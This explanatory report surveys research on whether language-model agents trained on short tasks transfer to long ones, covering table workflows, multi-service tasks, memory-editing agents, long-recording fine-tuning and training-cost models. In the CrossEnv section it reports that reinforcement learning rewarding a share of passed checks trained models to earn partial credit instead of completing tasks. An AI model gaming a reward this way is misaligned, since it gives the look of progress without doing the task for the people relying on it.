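### Table workflows of 4, 8 and 16 actions

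In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues gave agents jobs made of simple operations on tables, such as sorting the rows or keeping only certain columns. Each operation uses the table the previous one produced. At every turn the agent sees the tables made so far and two "recipes", each naming a tool, an input table, an output and the settings. One recipe is the correct next operation, and the other comes from elsewhere in the same job. The agent picks one and writes the tool call, and software does the calculation. A wrong call produces an error message and changes nothing, but it counts towards the agent's limit, which is twice the number of calls the job requires.

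They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters), by supervised fine-tuning on 800 correct actions from four-action jobs. In the full view, the model saw the contents of every table. In the compact view, it saw only the contents that the next correct action needed, plus the names of the other tables. The figures are completed jobs out of 20:

| Training | View in the test | 4 actions | 8 actions | 16 actions |
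|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-action jobs only | Full | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 4-action jobs only | Compact | not reported | 20 | 18 |
| Jobs of the tested length | Full | 20 | 20 | 17 |

The model trained on short jobs could not do the long ones in the full view, but with no further training it completed 18 of 20 long jobs in the compact view. So it had learned to choose a recipe and write the call, but failed to apply that skill when more of the job's state was visible. Success rates on long tasks don't show whether an agent never learned a skill and needs more training, or has the skill but can't apply it and may only need a better scaffold.

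Nie and colleagues also tested single decisions on 16-action jobs, restoring the correct state before each one so that earlier mistakes could not affect it. In the full view, the model got 79 of 80 decisions right in the first four actions, then 60, 49 and 42 of 80 in the following groups of four. There were two recipes to choose from, so guessing would get about 40 right. Self-conditioning can't explain the decline, because the model saw no mistakes of its own.

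Prompt length doesn't explain it either. Adding eight unrelated tables to eight-action jobs made the average prompt more than four times as long, but correct decisions fell only from 138 to 136 out of 160. The tables the job itself has produced may cause the trouble, since the recipes refer to them and an agent could easily confuse one with another.

### Why the compact view helps

The compact view makes the task easier by removing clutter and by revealing part of the answer. Suppose there is an old table and a new one, and the next step uses the new one. The compact view shows the contents of the new table and marks the old one only as "available". If the wrong recipe uses the old table, the agent can find the right recipe by picking the one whose input is visible. A scaffold in real use couldn't build this view, because building it requires knowing the correct next action in advance.

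To separate the two kinds of help, Nie and colleagues added a hint that named the input of the next correct action. In the full view, the model trained on short jobs completed 7 of 20 long jobs with the hint and none without it. In the compact view with the same hint, it completed 19, so knowing which table mattered was only part of the compact view's benefit.

They also tried showing the model only the two newest tables, a rule that a real scaffold could follow. On one set of 20 jobs, this raised correct decisions at 16 actions from 230 to 294 out of 320, but the model completed only 4 of the jobs. With the same rule, it completed 19 at four actions and 13 at eight, although the prompts were hardly shorter. Hiding old tables removed most of the wrong decisions, but a longer job still gave the model more chances to make one.

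### Changing the view without changing the length

In another experiment, Nie and colleagues kept the length at 16 actions in both training and testing and changed only the view. They trained one copy of each model in the full view and another in the compact view, using the same jobs and the same correct actions. They then tested both copies in both views. The figures are completed jobs out of 50:

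| Model | Trained full, tested full | Trained full, tested compact | Trained compact, tested full | Trained compact, tested compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, first run | 45 | 24 | 0 | 50 |
| 1.7B, second run | 49 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 1.7B, third run | 35 | 46 | 0 | 50 |
| 8B, one run | 50 | 50 | 0 | 49 |

The models trained in the compact view completed all or nearly all jobs in that view but none in the full view. Job length could not have caused the failures, because the models had practised jobs of the same length. They may have failed because they had learned to pick the recipe whose input was visible, a shortcut that is useless when every table is visible.

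Two further tests suggest that the shortcut isn't the whole explanation. When Nie and colleagues trained models on views that showed only the two newest tables, the models completed 38 to 44 of 50 jobs in that view but only 2 of 50 in the full view. They then designed jobs in which both recipes used the same visible table, so which tables were visible no longer revealed the answer. The right choice depended on whether that table contained a negative number. Models trained in the compact view chose correctly in both versions of all 50 pairs of jobs in that view, but in only 9 pairs in the full view.

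Training on both views did not solve the problem in a small trial. A model that saw half its examples in each view completed all ten test jobs in the compact view but only one in the full view. A model trained only in the full view completed eight in that view. The mixture might have worked with more examples, but the result shows that a small model can learn the same job as two separate skills.

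An agent's input changes as a task gets longer. At its 16th action, it sees tables, notes and error messages that didn't exist at its fourth. If its skill depends on how a short task looks, the skill won't carry over to longer ones, even when the next action is no harder than before.

### Retries and an injected error

A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, did much better without any training on these jobs. In the full view, it completed 19 of 20 eight-action jobs and 16 of 20 sixteen-action jobs, a retention factor (η) of 0.84. In the compact view, it completed all 20 jobs at both lengths.

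The agent finished 80% of the jobs because error messages and spare calls let it retry. In the full view, it made at least one wrong call in every 16-action job and used 22.8 calls on average. When Nie and colleagues tested its decisions one at a time, it got 82% right after the fourth action. At that accuracy, it would have completed the last 12 actions only about 9% of the time if every wrong choice had ended the job.

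Models make different mistakes at different moments, so their recovery rates are hard to compare. Nie and colleagues therefore gave two versions of an 8B model the same error. Each job began with four correct actions. The researchers then made one wrong call for the model and left it 27 calls to complete the remaining 12 actions. The version trained in the full view finished all 50 jobs in each view without another wrong call. The version trained in the compact view finished 49 jobs in that view but none in the full view, where it kept making wrong calls until it ran out of calls.

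Recovery, like ordinary performance, therefore depended on the view. The second version could respond to an error message only when the rest of the screen looked familiar. The test was easy because a wrong call did no damage and the agent only had to choose again. In a software project, a bad edit can stay in the code and cause failures much later.

### A different pattern in ScienceWorld

The results were different in ScienceWorld, a text simulator in which an agent carries out school science experiments such as boiling a liquid or growing a plant. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on correct action sequences. Training in a compact view raised its agreement with the correct actions from about 35% to 79% in that view and 77% in the full view. On a separate set of tests, this model completed 8 of 30 attempts in the full view and 6 of 30 in the compact one. The model trained in the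 full view completed 7 of 30 in the full view and none in the compact one. If anything, performance fell when the model moved from the full view to the compact one, the opposite of the earlier result.

The model was larger and the tasks more varied than in the main table experiments, and the researchers built the views differently, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. But an agent's skill doesn't always depend so heavily on the view it practised with.

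ScienceWorld also provides a test of length. One version of the model trained only on experiments with at most 24 actions in the reference solution, and another trained on a mixture of lengths. Each figure covers ten experiments and three training runs:

| Actions in the reference solution | Trained on short only | Trained on mixed lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 24 | 26 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 25 to 40 | 15 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
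| 41 to 100 | 5 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

The success rate of the model trained on short experiments fell by more than half on long ones, but it did as well there as the model trained on longer experiments. The model trained on longer experiments agreed with the reference solution more often on long experiments (81% of actions against 66%), but it didn't complete more of them. It also did worse on short experiments, possibly because practice on long tasks can teach an agent to keep working after it should have stopped. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) found this side effect in command-line agents.

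These figures are a weak measure of the effect of length. The short experiments mostly involved melting and mixing chemicals, while the long ones covered all five kinds of experiment. The two models also had different amounts of training data. Every attempt had a limit of 100 actions, so an agent had 80 actions to spare in a 20-action experiment but only 10 in a 90-action one.

### Workflows across several services

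In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on jobs closer to everyday office work. An agent might book a flight and a hotel, then reserve a restaurant near the hotel at a time that fits the flight's arrival. Each booking happens in a separate simulated service, and later steps depend on information from earlier ones. Software checks the result.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters in five stages:

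| Stage | Content | Method | Tasks | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One service | Supervised fine-tuning | 800 | 4.7 |
| 2 | Two services in one line of business | Reinforcement learning | 579 | 4.8 |
| 3 | Three or more services in one line of business | Reinforcement learning | 620 | 8.7 |
| 4 | Three or more services across several lines of business | Reinforcement learning | 600 | 12.7 |
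| 5 | As stage 4, with questions to the user | Reinforcement learning | 355 | 13.8 |

No training task required more than 14 tool calls. Yu and colleagues tested models from the first four stages on 40 tasks of 16 to 18 calls and 40 of 24 to 28. Between stages 1 and 4, the 4B and 8B models improved on both sets, but the 1.7B model got worse on longer tasks in the later stages.

The score in this test is the average share of checks that a model passed. Passing most of the checks is much easier than completing the whole task. An agent that passes eight of a trip's ten checks scores 80%, even if it reserved the restaurant for the wrong day. After stage 3, the 8B model passed fewer checks on the final result even though it used more of the required tools. The reinforcement learning also rewarded the share of checks passed, so it trained the models to earn partial credit. Yu and colleagues say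 that these results don't establish reliable completion of much longer workflows.

A test of new combinations of services used the stricter measure, in which every requirement had to be met. The 8B model gained 28 percentage points over its untrained version on pairs of services that had appeared together in training, and 16 points on familiar services in new pairs. The corresponding gains were 30 and 24 points for the 4B model, and 6.7 and 5.3 points for the 1.7B model. Most of the gain carried over to new combinations, but these tests did not use longer workflows.

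Yu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the same 8B model on either single services or linked ones. Before this training, the model correctly used the output of one service in another 8.3% of the time. Training on linked services raised this to 11.7%, while training on single services lowered it to 1.7%. Success at the later steps of a job was 33.3% after linked training and 28.3% after single-service training. As with the chained mathematics problems of Motwani and colleagues, short tasks were most useful when they included links between steps.

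### Agents that control their own memory

If a growing record stops skills from transferring, an agent could learn to keep the record small. In *MEM1*, Zhou, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to search for answers while keeping only a short note of what it knew. At each turn, the model rewrote the note and lost access to nearly everything earlier. The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, so the model had to learn for itself what to keep.

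The model was trained on tasks that combined two questions and tested on tasks that combined up to 16. At 16 questions, it was more accurate than every other system compared. It scored 3.5 times as high as a model from the same family with twice as many parameters but without this training, and used 3.7 times less memory.

*Memory as Action* (2025) reports a similar result for an agent that deletes parts of its own history. After training on tasks with at most three objectives, the agent reached 54.3% accuracy on tasks with eight, compared with 39.3% for Search-R1, an earlier search agent that doesn't edit its history. The trained agent typically finished an objective and then deleted about six old records at once.

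In both cases, the agent decides what to keep, so the results are more relevant to real use than those obtained with a view prepared by researchers who know the next correct action. The short note may also explain why skill can carry over so far: it makes question 16 look much like question 2, so a longer task contains fewer unfamiliar states and comes closer to what the theorem on horizon generalization assumes.

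But each MEM1 task joined separate questions into one request, and the answer to one did not affect the next. METR would count this as a short task repeated 16 times. An agent can safely discard the details of each question once it has the answer, but in a software project, a detail from the first week may matter in the tenth, and leaving it out of the agent's notes would cause an error that the agent couldn't trace.

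### How the experiments differ

The experiments disagree partly because they test different things. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of long-horizon agents, separate the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can read at once and whether information persists between steps. A longer test usually changes more than one of these:

| Experiment | Training method | Longest training task | Longest test task | Main complication |
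|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table workflows | Supervised | 4 actions | 16 actions | More tables in view |
| ScienceWorld | Supervised | 24 actions | 100 actions | Different mix of experiments |
| Linked services | Supervised, then reinforcement | 14 calls | 28 calls | Partial credit in the score |
| MEM1 | Reinforcement | 2 questions | 16 questions | Separate questions |
| Memory as Action | Reinforcement | 3 objectives | 8 objectives | Agent also edits its history |

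The best results in the table come from reinforcement learning. It lets a model practise continuing after its own mistakes, which plausibly helps on long tasks, whereas supervised training uses only correct histories. But these results don't show that reinforcement learning transfers better, because none of the studies trained the same model on the same short tasks with both methods and then compared the results on longer ones.

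Kim and colleagues came closest to changing only length. They kept the rules and the reasoning the same and varied the number of actions in Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Increasing length alone made reinforcement learning unstable. They stabilised it by bundling several steps into one action or by setting subgoals, and the horizon generalization they reported came from agents trained this way. But bundling also reduces the number of decisions in the test, so a 40-move puzzle takes only ten decisions if each action makes four moves.

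The length of the training tasks may matter as much as how much longer the test tasks are. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a study of tool use in a type of neural network with a fixed-size memory, defines length generalization as low error on problems of any size, if training included problems above some minimum size. Four table operations might be below such a minimum and 14 service calls above it. To check this, researchers would have to vary the length of the training tasks and keep the test the same.

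Some long tasks also have harder steps, so training on easier tasks may not be enough. AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated phone apps, sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 8B models trained on the two easier levels solved at most 1.6% of the hardest tasks. In *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), Pu, Li and colleagues included the hardest tasks when training a 14B model, which solved 86.9% of the same 168 test tasks. Of those test tasks, 63 were at the hardest level, so the model solved at least about 65% of the hardest tasks, even if all its failures were among them.

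The second model was larger, and it had more turns in the test than in training, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of training on harder tasks. But it shows that these tasks were within reach of a fairly small model, and that training on easier ones was not enough for the 8B models.

### What small models can show about frontier systems

Experiments on small models can show that a failure is possible and how to detect it. The table workflows show that an agent can have the skill for a long task but fail to use it because of how the scaffold presents the state. Anyone can run the same test on a frontier agent by repeating a task and changing only how the state is presented. But the size of the effect in a 1.7B model is weak evidence of its size in a model hundreds of times larger.

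There are good reasons to expect it to be smaller. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 800 examples of one kind of job, which encourages a model to rely on superficial features of that job, whereas frontier developers train on a huge variety of tasks and formats. The untrained 27B model already kept most of its success when the table jobs doubled in length, though size may not be the only reason, since it is also a newer model. In *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026), a 14B model trained on basic command-line tasks roughly matched an untrained 235B model on longer ones, but remained well behind Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters and got 53% right at the longest setting.

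Frontier agents still do worse on longer tasks, but perhaps for other reasons. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), all ten general-purpose agents, including GPT-6 Astra, scored lower as puzzles required more steps. Yet Astra was very good at tracking a puzzle's state. It solved one sorting puzzle in 65 changes, while a human player needed 431 and restarted 17 times. Astra did badly on puzzles in which a move has to leave later moves open. In one such puzzle, no agent cleared more than four of the eight hard levels, while the human cleared all eight. The comparison includes only one person, but it suggests that a frontier agent may still judge moves poorly even when it tracks state well.

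The tasks are also very short by time-horizon standards. A person could probably do 16 simple table operations in under half an hour, and a working week is more than six doublings longer than that. As in the running-total test, the agent is given the plan.

### What the experiments say about later doublings

Neither the table workflows nor CrossEnv measures whether later doublings of task length take less training than earlier ones. That would require measuring the training needed for at least two successive doublings, with the agent reaching the same standard each time. Yu and colleagues chose the number of tasks in each stage in advance, instead of training until the model reached a set success rate. Each stage also added services or lines of business, so the training needed would not depend on length alone.

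The table workflows give a rough indication of the doubling difficulty factor, d. Nie and colleagues trained separate copies of the 1.7B model on jobs of each length and checked their decisions after every 20 training updates. Accuracy first reached about 99% after 40 updates for 4-action jobs, 60 for 8-action jobs and 80 for 16-action jobs. Each doubling in length took 20 more updates, so d would be 1 if those extra updates measured the difficulty of a doubling.

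That estimate is very uncertain. Checks every 20 updates are too coarse to distinguish a d of 0.7 from one of 1.3, and each length had only one training run. Updates for longer jobs also involved more text, which raises d if effort is measured in computing power. The standard also differed between lengths, because an accuracy of 98.75% per action gives a 95% chance of completing four actions without a mistake, but only 82% for 16. Most importantly, each copy started from the same untrained model, so none of them could build on skills from shorter jobs. To measure what transfer saves, researchers would have to continue training the four-action model on eight actions, then 16, then 32, and compare the added effort at each length with the effort of training a model from scratch.

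## Training language-model agents on long tasks, and what it costs

Research teams keep building longer training tasks, even though long attempts use more computing power and a single score at the end gives little information about which of several hundred actions helped. They would have little reason to do this if short tasks taught agents everything they need for long ones. Their results suggest that long tasks teach agents things that short ones leave out, though a fairly small amount of long training may be enough once an agent has learned the basics.

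### What agents miss when they train only on short tasks

*Back to Basics* (2026) trained a web agent on episodes that required only one or two basic skills, then gave it whole tasks. On WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the agent stopped too soon. Its median attempt lasted 8 steps, compared with 40 before the training. To see whether stopping early was the only problem, the paper trained another copy on the same episodes without the final "done" step. This copy usually kept going until it ran out of actions, but it completed only 22.5% of tasks, compared with 20.3% for the first copy, and chance could easily explain the difference. The paper's full system, MiniWebAgent, completed 36.4%, so more of the tasks were feasible. Even with more steps, the agent couldn't combine the skills it had practised separately.

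Persistence helps some agents. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) took a model with 12 billion parameters and, without further training, told it to think again whenever it declared a web task finished. Its success rate rose from 23% to at least 28%, or about three more of the 62 test tasks. Using the same computing power for longer reasoning before each action added less than three percentage points, probably because more thinking gives an agent no new information about the website. But after too many reminders, the agent began to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

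Running a model differently can also extend the gains from short training to longer reasoning. *Reasoning Cache* describes a method that relies on models being good at summarising their own work. With it, models kept improving at lengths about ten times those they had trained on. However, the extra length was in reasoning about a problem, not in a longer chain of actions that change files or websites.

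### Splitting long attempts into pieces

PaperBench is a benchmark in which an agent reads a machine learning paper and tries to reproduce its results in code. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours and far exceed the context window. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model for this task in three steps.

They first fine-tuned the model on general knowledge, coding, mathematics and search. They then collected thousands of recordings of Claude 4.5 Sonnet reproducing published papers, and cut each recording into overlapping pieces that fit in the context window. Every piece begins with the task and the part where the agent reads the paper. For a 700-turn recording, one piece might contain that opening and turns 50 to 250, and the next the same opening and turns 200 to 400. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a time limit of two hours, then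 four, then six. Another language model scored the code against a marking scheme, so even unfinished work could earn a reward.

| Training so far | Average PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning | 38.6 |
| Plus split recordings | 55.9 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.3 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.7 |
| Plus reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.6 |

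The split recordings account for 17 of the 24 points gained. They also lengthened the average attempt from 115 turns and 1.5 hours to 733 turns and 8.9 hours, so some of the gain may come from persistence rather than better planning. Reinforcement learning added less, but its gains did not shrink as the time limit rose from two hours (1.4 points) to four (1.4) and six (3.9). This tentatively supports the idea that extra length gets easier, but the result rests on only 20 papers, and each stage added training as well as time.

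The pieces are short excerpts from long tasks rather than separate short tasks. One that starts at turn 600 begins with a half-finished program and a string of failed experiments. An agent first had to get through the whole task to produce these pieces, as with OpenAI Five's 34-second pieces of full-length games.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the reinforcement learning helped with other, mostly shorter tasks. After it, the model fixed 314 of 500 software bugs, up from 304, and completed 8 of 48 command-line tasks, up from 7, and 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15. The gains are small, and the first two could be due to chance. None of the comparisons includes a model that received the same amount of training on short tasks, so we can't tell how much of KLong's improvement depended on the length of its training tasks.

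### Fewer but longer recordings

Asking for a longer task doesn't guarantee that an agent will have to do more work. If the task is to write a function that the supplied files already contain, the agent may only need to change one number. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes TerminalHorizon, a system built to catch such shortcuts in training tasks for command-line agents.

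The system starts from a real professional problem and builds a task with instructions, files and hidden tests. A separate agent then attempts the task without seeing the solution. If the agent can skip work the task was meant to require, the system rebuilds the task. Once a task passes this check, the system adds requirements that depend on earlier results, so the agent has to go back and extend its earlier work. Zou and colleagues produced 1,535 tasks this way, recorded a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempting them, and kept 2,852 recordings. The recordings average 53 turns, compared with 4 to 16 for nine other datasets of command-line tasks.

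They used the recordings to fine-tune Qwen3.5-27B, and compared it with other models that started from the same base model and ran in the same scaffold:

| Model | Training recordings | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, without this training | none | 41.6% |
| RST-27B | 327,200 | 49.4% |
| Terminal-Universe-27B | 32,000 | 52.8% |
| TerminalHorizon-27B | 2,852 | 55.8% |

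Counting recordings exaggerates the saving, because TerminalHorizon's recordings are longer. Together they contain about 151,000 turns. RST tasks average about 11 turns, so its 327,200 recordings contain about 3.5 million turns, or 23 times as many. Terminal-Universe would also have more turns than TerminalHorizon if its recordings average more than 4.7 turns, as those in seven of the nine comparison datasets do. Long recordings therefore seem to be more useful per turn as well as per recording. But the datasets also differ in the quality of their tasks and perhaps in the models that supplied the recordings. A cleaner test would be to cut the TerminalHorizon tasks into short, separate exercises and train another copy of the model on those.

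The training also helped with tasks that involved little use of the command line. Success rose from 5.5% to 17.2% on AutomationBench, which covers office automation, and from 20.5% to 31.8% on VitaBench, which covers consumer services. In simulated customer service, it rose by 5.5 percentage points for an airline and 2.6 for a shop. These gains suggest that the model learned something more general than terminal commands. They are weaker evidence that long tasks are the best way to teach it, because these benchmarks compare the trained model only with the same model before this training.

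### Raising the turn limit during training

Some researchers keep the same tasks and let the agent take more turns as it improves. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, compared this with fixed limits on a search task. With a limit of ten turns from the start, the agent learned quickly at first, but its performance then collapsed. With a limit of five, training was stable but stopped improving. A limit that rose in stages avoided both problems and led to the highest final performance. The table gives success rates for a 7B model on three tests:

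| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Rising limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 9.8% | 22% | 26% |
| Search questions | 18.8% | 34% | 38.3% |
| TextCraft (a crafting game) | 42% | 89% | 91% |

Most of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning itself. The category scores imply that the WebArena test had 50 tasks, so the rising limit added only two successes there. The search result is more convincing, with 17 more correct answers out of 400.

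Shen and colleagues used a similar schedule to train their web agent on more than 100,000 generated tasks. They wanted it to learn to finish tasks efficiently before it had room to explore, because agents given a lot of room from the start can learn to click around without making progress. Training raised the agent's score by 9 points on one benchmark and 8 on another, but those gains reflect the whole method, not just the schedule.

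Raising the turn limit eventually stops helping. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) reports clear plateaus on two tool-use benchmarks, starting at a number of turns that varies by task. Once an agent has enough turns to finish a task, extra turns teach it little. Raising the limit can help an agent master the tasks it has, but extending its time horizon also requires longer tasks.

### Long and short recordings compared

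*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* provides the most useful data on cost. The study used 59,407 recordings of command-line work to fine-tune copies of an 8B model on only the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each recording. Two more copies were trained on the first 8,000 tokens of each, then on a selection of longer recordings. Each copy attempted every test task eight times.

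| Tokens used from each recording | Training time | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10.2 hours | 78 | 24 |
| 8,000 | 21.7 hours | 97 | 25 |
| 12,000 | 35.4 hours | 111 | 29 |
| 16,000 | 50.8 hours | 110 | 26 |
| 8,000, then selected 12,000 | 33.5 hours | 121 | 27 |
| 8,000, then selected 16,000 | 39.1 hours | 122 | 28 |

Longer recordings helped up to 12,000 tokens. Many of the extra successes came from attempts in which the agent recovered after something went wrong, which rose from 61 to 82. But each additional success took 0.6 hours of training when going from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, and 2.2 hours when going from 8,000 to 16,000. The researchers attribute this increase to greater variation in the later parts of recordings, which means a model needs more examples to learn from them.

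The two-stage method did much better. The copy that moved from 8,000 to 12,000 tokens had ten more successes than the one that used 12,000 throughout, and took slightly less time in total. This is close to a comparison at equal compute, and it supports learning the basics from short material and then adding a limited amount of long material. The second stage used only the half of the long recordings whose later parts were most probable under the first-stage model. With 16,000 tokens, however, the least probable half worked almost as well (120 successes against 122), so the order of training may matter more than the choice of recordings. Some of the gain could also come from extra training of any kind, which could be tested with a longer run on 8,000 tokens alone.

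Developers can also use more computing power to make up for having fewer long training examples. Motwani and colleagues found that they could replace some of their long chains of mathematics problems with cheaper short ones and recover the lost performance by training for longer. This substitution may not work when the long tasks involve situations that short ones never reach.

### Less feedback for more computing power

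Task length is a bigger problem for reinforcement learning than for imitation. Kim and colleagues attribute the instability they found on long tasks to rare rewards and the difficulty of credit assignment. Bundled actions and subgoals reduce both problems because the agent makes fewer decisions before each reward. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) also points out that the same action can lead to success in one attempt and failure in the next because of what happens afterwards, and that this noise can grow exponentially with task length. An attempt that fills the context window before the agent gives its answer may earn no reward, so *LexiHorizon* (2026) combines a larger window with a rule that keeps only recent tool outputs in full.

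In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that moving from text prediction to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn from per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. A model learning to predict text gets information from every token, while a model trained on pass-or-fail results may write tens of thousands of tokens and receive at most one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Longer tasks make this worse, because doubling an attempt from 10,000 tokens to 20,000 doesn't increase the information the model receives at the end.

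An attempt yields at most one bit of information on average, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster and writer, noted in *RL Is Even More Information Inefficient Than You Thought* (2025) that the amount depends on the success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time gets the full bit. At a 10% success rate it gets 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08, because nearly every attempt fails, as expected. If doubling the length of a task cuts the success rate from 50% to 10%, the information per token drops to less than a quarter of what it was. A length curriculum avoids much of the loss from the lower success rate by keeping that rate near 50%.

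One good reply to Ord's argument is that some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from text concerns wording and obscure facts, while a pass or fail shows whether a whole strategy worked. If a model already has most of the skills it needs, a few bits may be enough to make it use them, as one would expect if skills transfer. Another reply is that developers can provide more than one bit. KLong's marking scheme gave partial credit, and Chen and colleagues' survey of long-horizon agents describes a general move towards feedback on individual steps.

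Richer feedback has had modest effects so far. In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) first trained agents with hints about what to do, then with more detail about the state of the task. Average scores in the ordinary environments, which lack this help, rose by 2.8 percentage points. But the trained agents did worse in some tests where the user had left out essential information, perhaps because they had learned to follow cues rather than question the request.

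Imitation largely avoids the problem, because a model can learn from every token of a recorded attempt. That helps explain why KLong gained so much more from the recordings than from reinforcement learning. But KLong and TerminalHorizon both learned from stronger models. A company training the strongest model can copy only recordings of people and of its own earlier models, so it has to rely more on reinforcement learning, where longer tasks add most to the cost of training.

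Long attempts also take time that adding processors can't reduce. If every update waits for 12-hour attempts to finish, 100 updates take 50 days. Limiting attempts to two hours reduces that to about eight days. Liu and colleagues considered reinforcement learning on complete attempts infeasible for this reason, and let unfinished attempts continue into the next round to keep their processors busy.

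### Cotra's effective horizon length

Ajeya Cotra asked an early version of this question in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report on how much computing power it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy. For models trained from scratch, the estimate has the form

training compute = F × H × N

where F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second" (roughly the experience a person gets through in a second), N is the number of samples it needs, and H is the effective horizon length. Cotra defined H as the amount of experience a model has to process, on average, before one can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse.

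H can be much shorter than the task. A model that learns to write by predicting the next word gets feedback within a second, even if the book took a year to write. A model that runs a company and learns only from the annual profit has an H of about a year, and with the same F and N it would need around 30 million times as much training compute as a model with an H of one second. Cotra was unsure which case was closer to the truth, so the report included values from one second to about 30 years, with the most weight on a middle range of about 17 minutes to 12 days.

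Transfer could remove most of that difference. Suppose a model needs a million samples, and each takes 1,000 units of compute because the feedback comes late. The total is a billion units. If the model can instead learn nearly everything from samples that take one unit each, and needs only 1,000 of the longer ones, the total is about two million units, or 500 times less. Cotra had acknowledged that models trained over short horizons might do much useful work, and in a 2022 update she wrote that such training had come to seem more plausible.

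The saving happens only once, though. If the model still needs 1,000 expensive samples each time they double in length, d remains 2.

### The break-even rate

For doublings to get cheaper, the number of long attempts has to fall fast enough to make up for their rising cost. Suppose a developer doubles an agent's time horizon by training it on tasks of the new length, and an attempt costs one unit per hour of task length. The first stage takes 1,000 attempts at two-hour tasks, or 2,000 units. The table shows the cost of each stage if later stages need the same number of attempts as the one before, or only a fraction of it:

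| Attempts needed, as a share of the previous stage | 2-hour tasks | 4-hour tasks | 8-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 2 |
| 70% | 2,000 | 2,800 | 3,920 | 5,488 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 40% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,280 | 1,024 | 0.8 |

The break-even rate is 50%, where each doubling needs half as many attempts as the last and takes the same amount of training. At 70%, each doubling takes more training than the last, even though the agent needs fewer attempts. At 40%, the training needed shrinks so quickly that the total never exceeds 10,000 units, however many doublings there are.

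More generally, if each doubling multiplies the cost of an attempt by m and the number of attempts by r, then d = m × r, and the break-even value of r is 1/m. In the experiment with shortened recordings, training time rose by a factor of 2.1 from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and by 2.3 from 8,000 to 16,000, so the break-even value of r would be about 47% for the first doubling and 43% for the second. Developers can lower m by having agents practise only part of a long task, or by using notes to keep the context short. If m were 1.5, the number of attempts would only have to fall to 67% of its previous level at each doubling.

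Noisier feedback raises r. If transfer cut the required attempts to 40% but noisier feedback multiplied them by 1.5, r would be 0.6. With m at 2, d would be 1.2, and growth would slow despite a large benefit from transfer.

The two-stage run gives one rough, real example of r and m. The stage at 16,000 tokens used 33% as many recordings as the stage at 8,000, and each recording took about 2.4 times as long to train on, so the second stage took 0.81 times as long as the first. If every later doubling followed that pattern, d would be well below 1. But some fall in training time was likely because the first stage had to turn a general model into a command-line agent, while the second only had to improve it. The researchers also chose how many recordings to keep, instead of training until the agent's time horizon had doubled.

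## What agent transcripts show about planning, checking, recovery and tool use

A transcript is the full record of an agent's attempt at a task, including its written reasoning, its actions and their results. Benchmark scores measure how often an agent fails, and transcripts can help researchers see why. Practice on short tasks should help with long ones too if agents fail at both because of the same weaknesses. If agents fail long tasks in new ways, those tasks probably require something that agents don't learn from short ones.

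### METR's comparison of older and newer models

Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released about a year later. They gave each failure one label:

| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
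| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The biggest change is that newer models repeat failed actions less. In one attempt, GPT-4 Turbo put a misplaced backslash in a Python file and tried many times to fix it before giving up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also got stuck while editing a file, but eventually rewrote the whole file. Kwa and colleagues concluded that time horizons had grown mainly because models had become more reliable, adapted better to mistakes, and improved at logical reasoning and tool use. Apart from logical reasoning, these are close to the general agentic skills that are claimed to transfer from short to long tasks.

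However, o1 ran in a different scaffold from GPT-4, whose scaffold prompted for one command at a time. The o1 scaffold prompted for six possible commands, three of which had to ignore the current plan, then had the model score all six and ran the highest-scoring one. That would discourage repetition even if the model itself had not improved.

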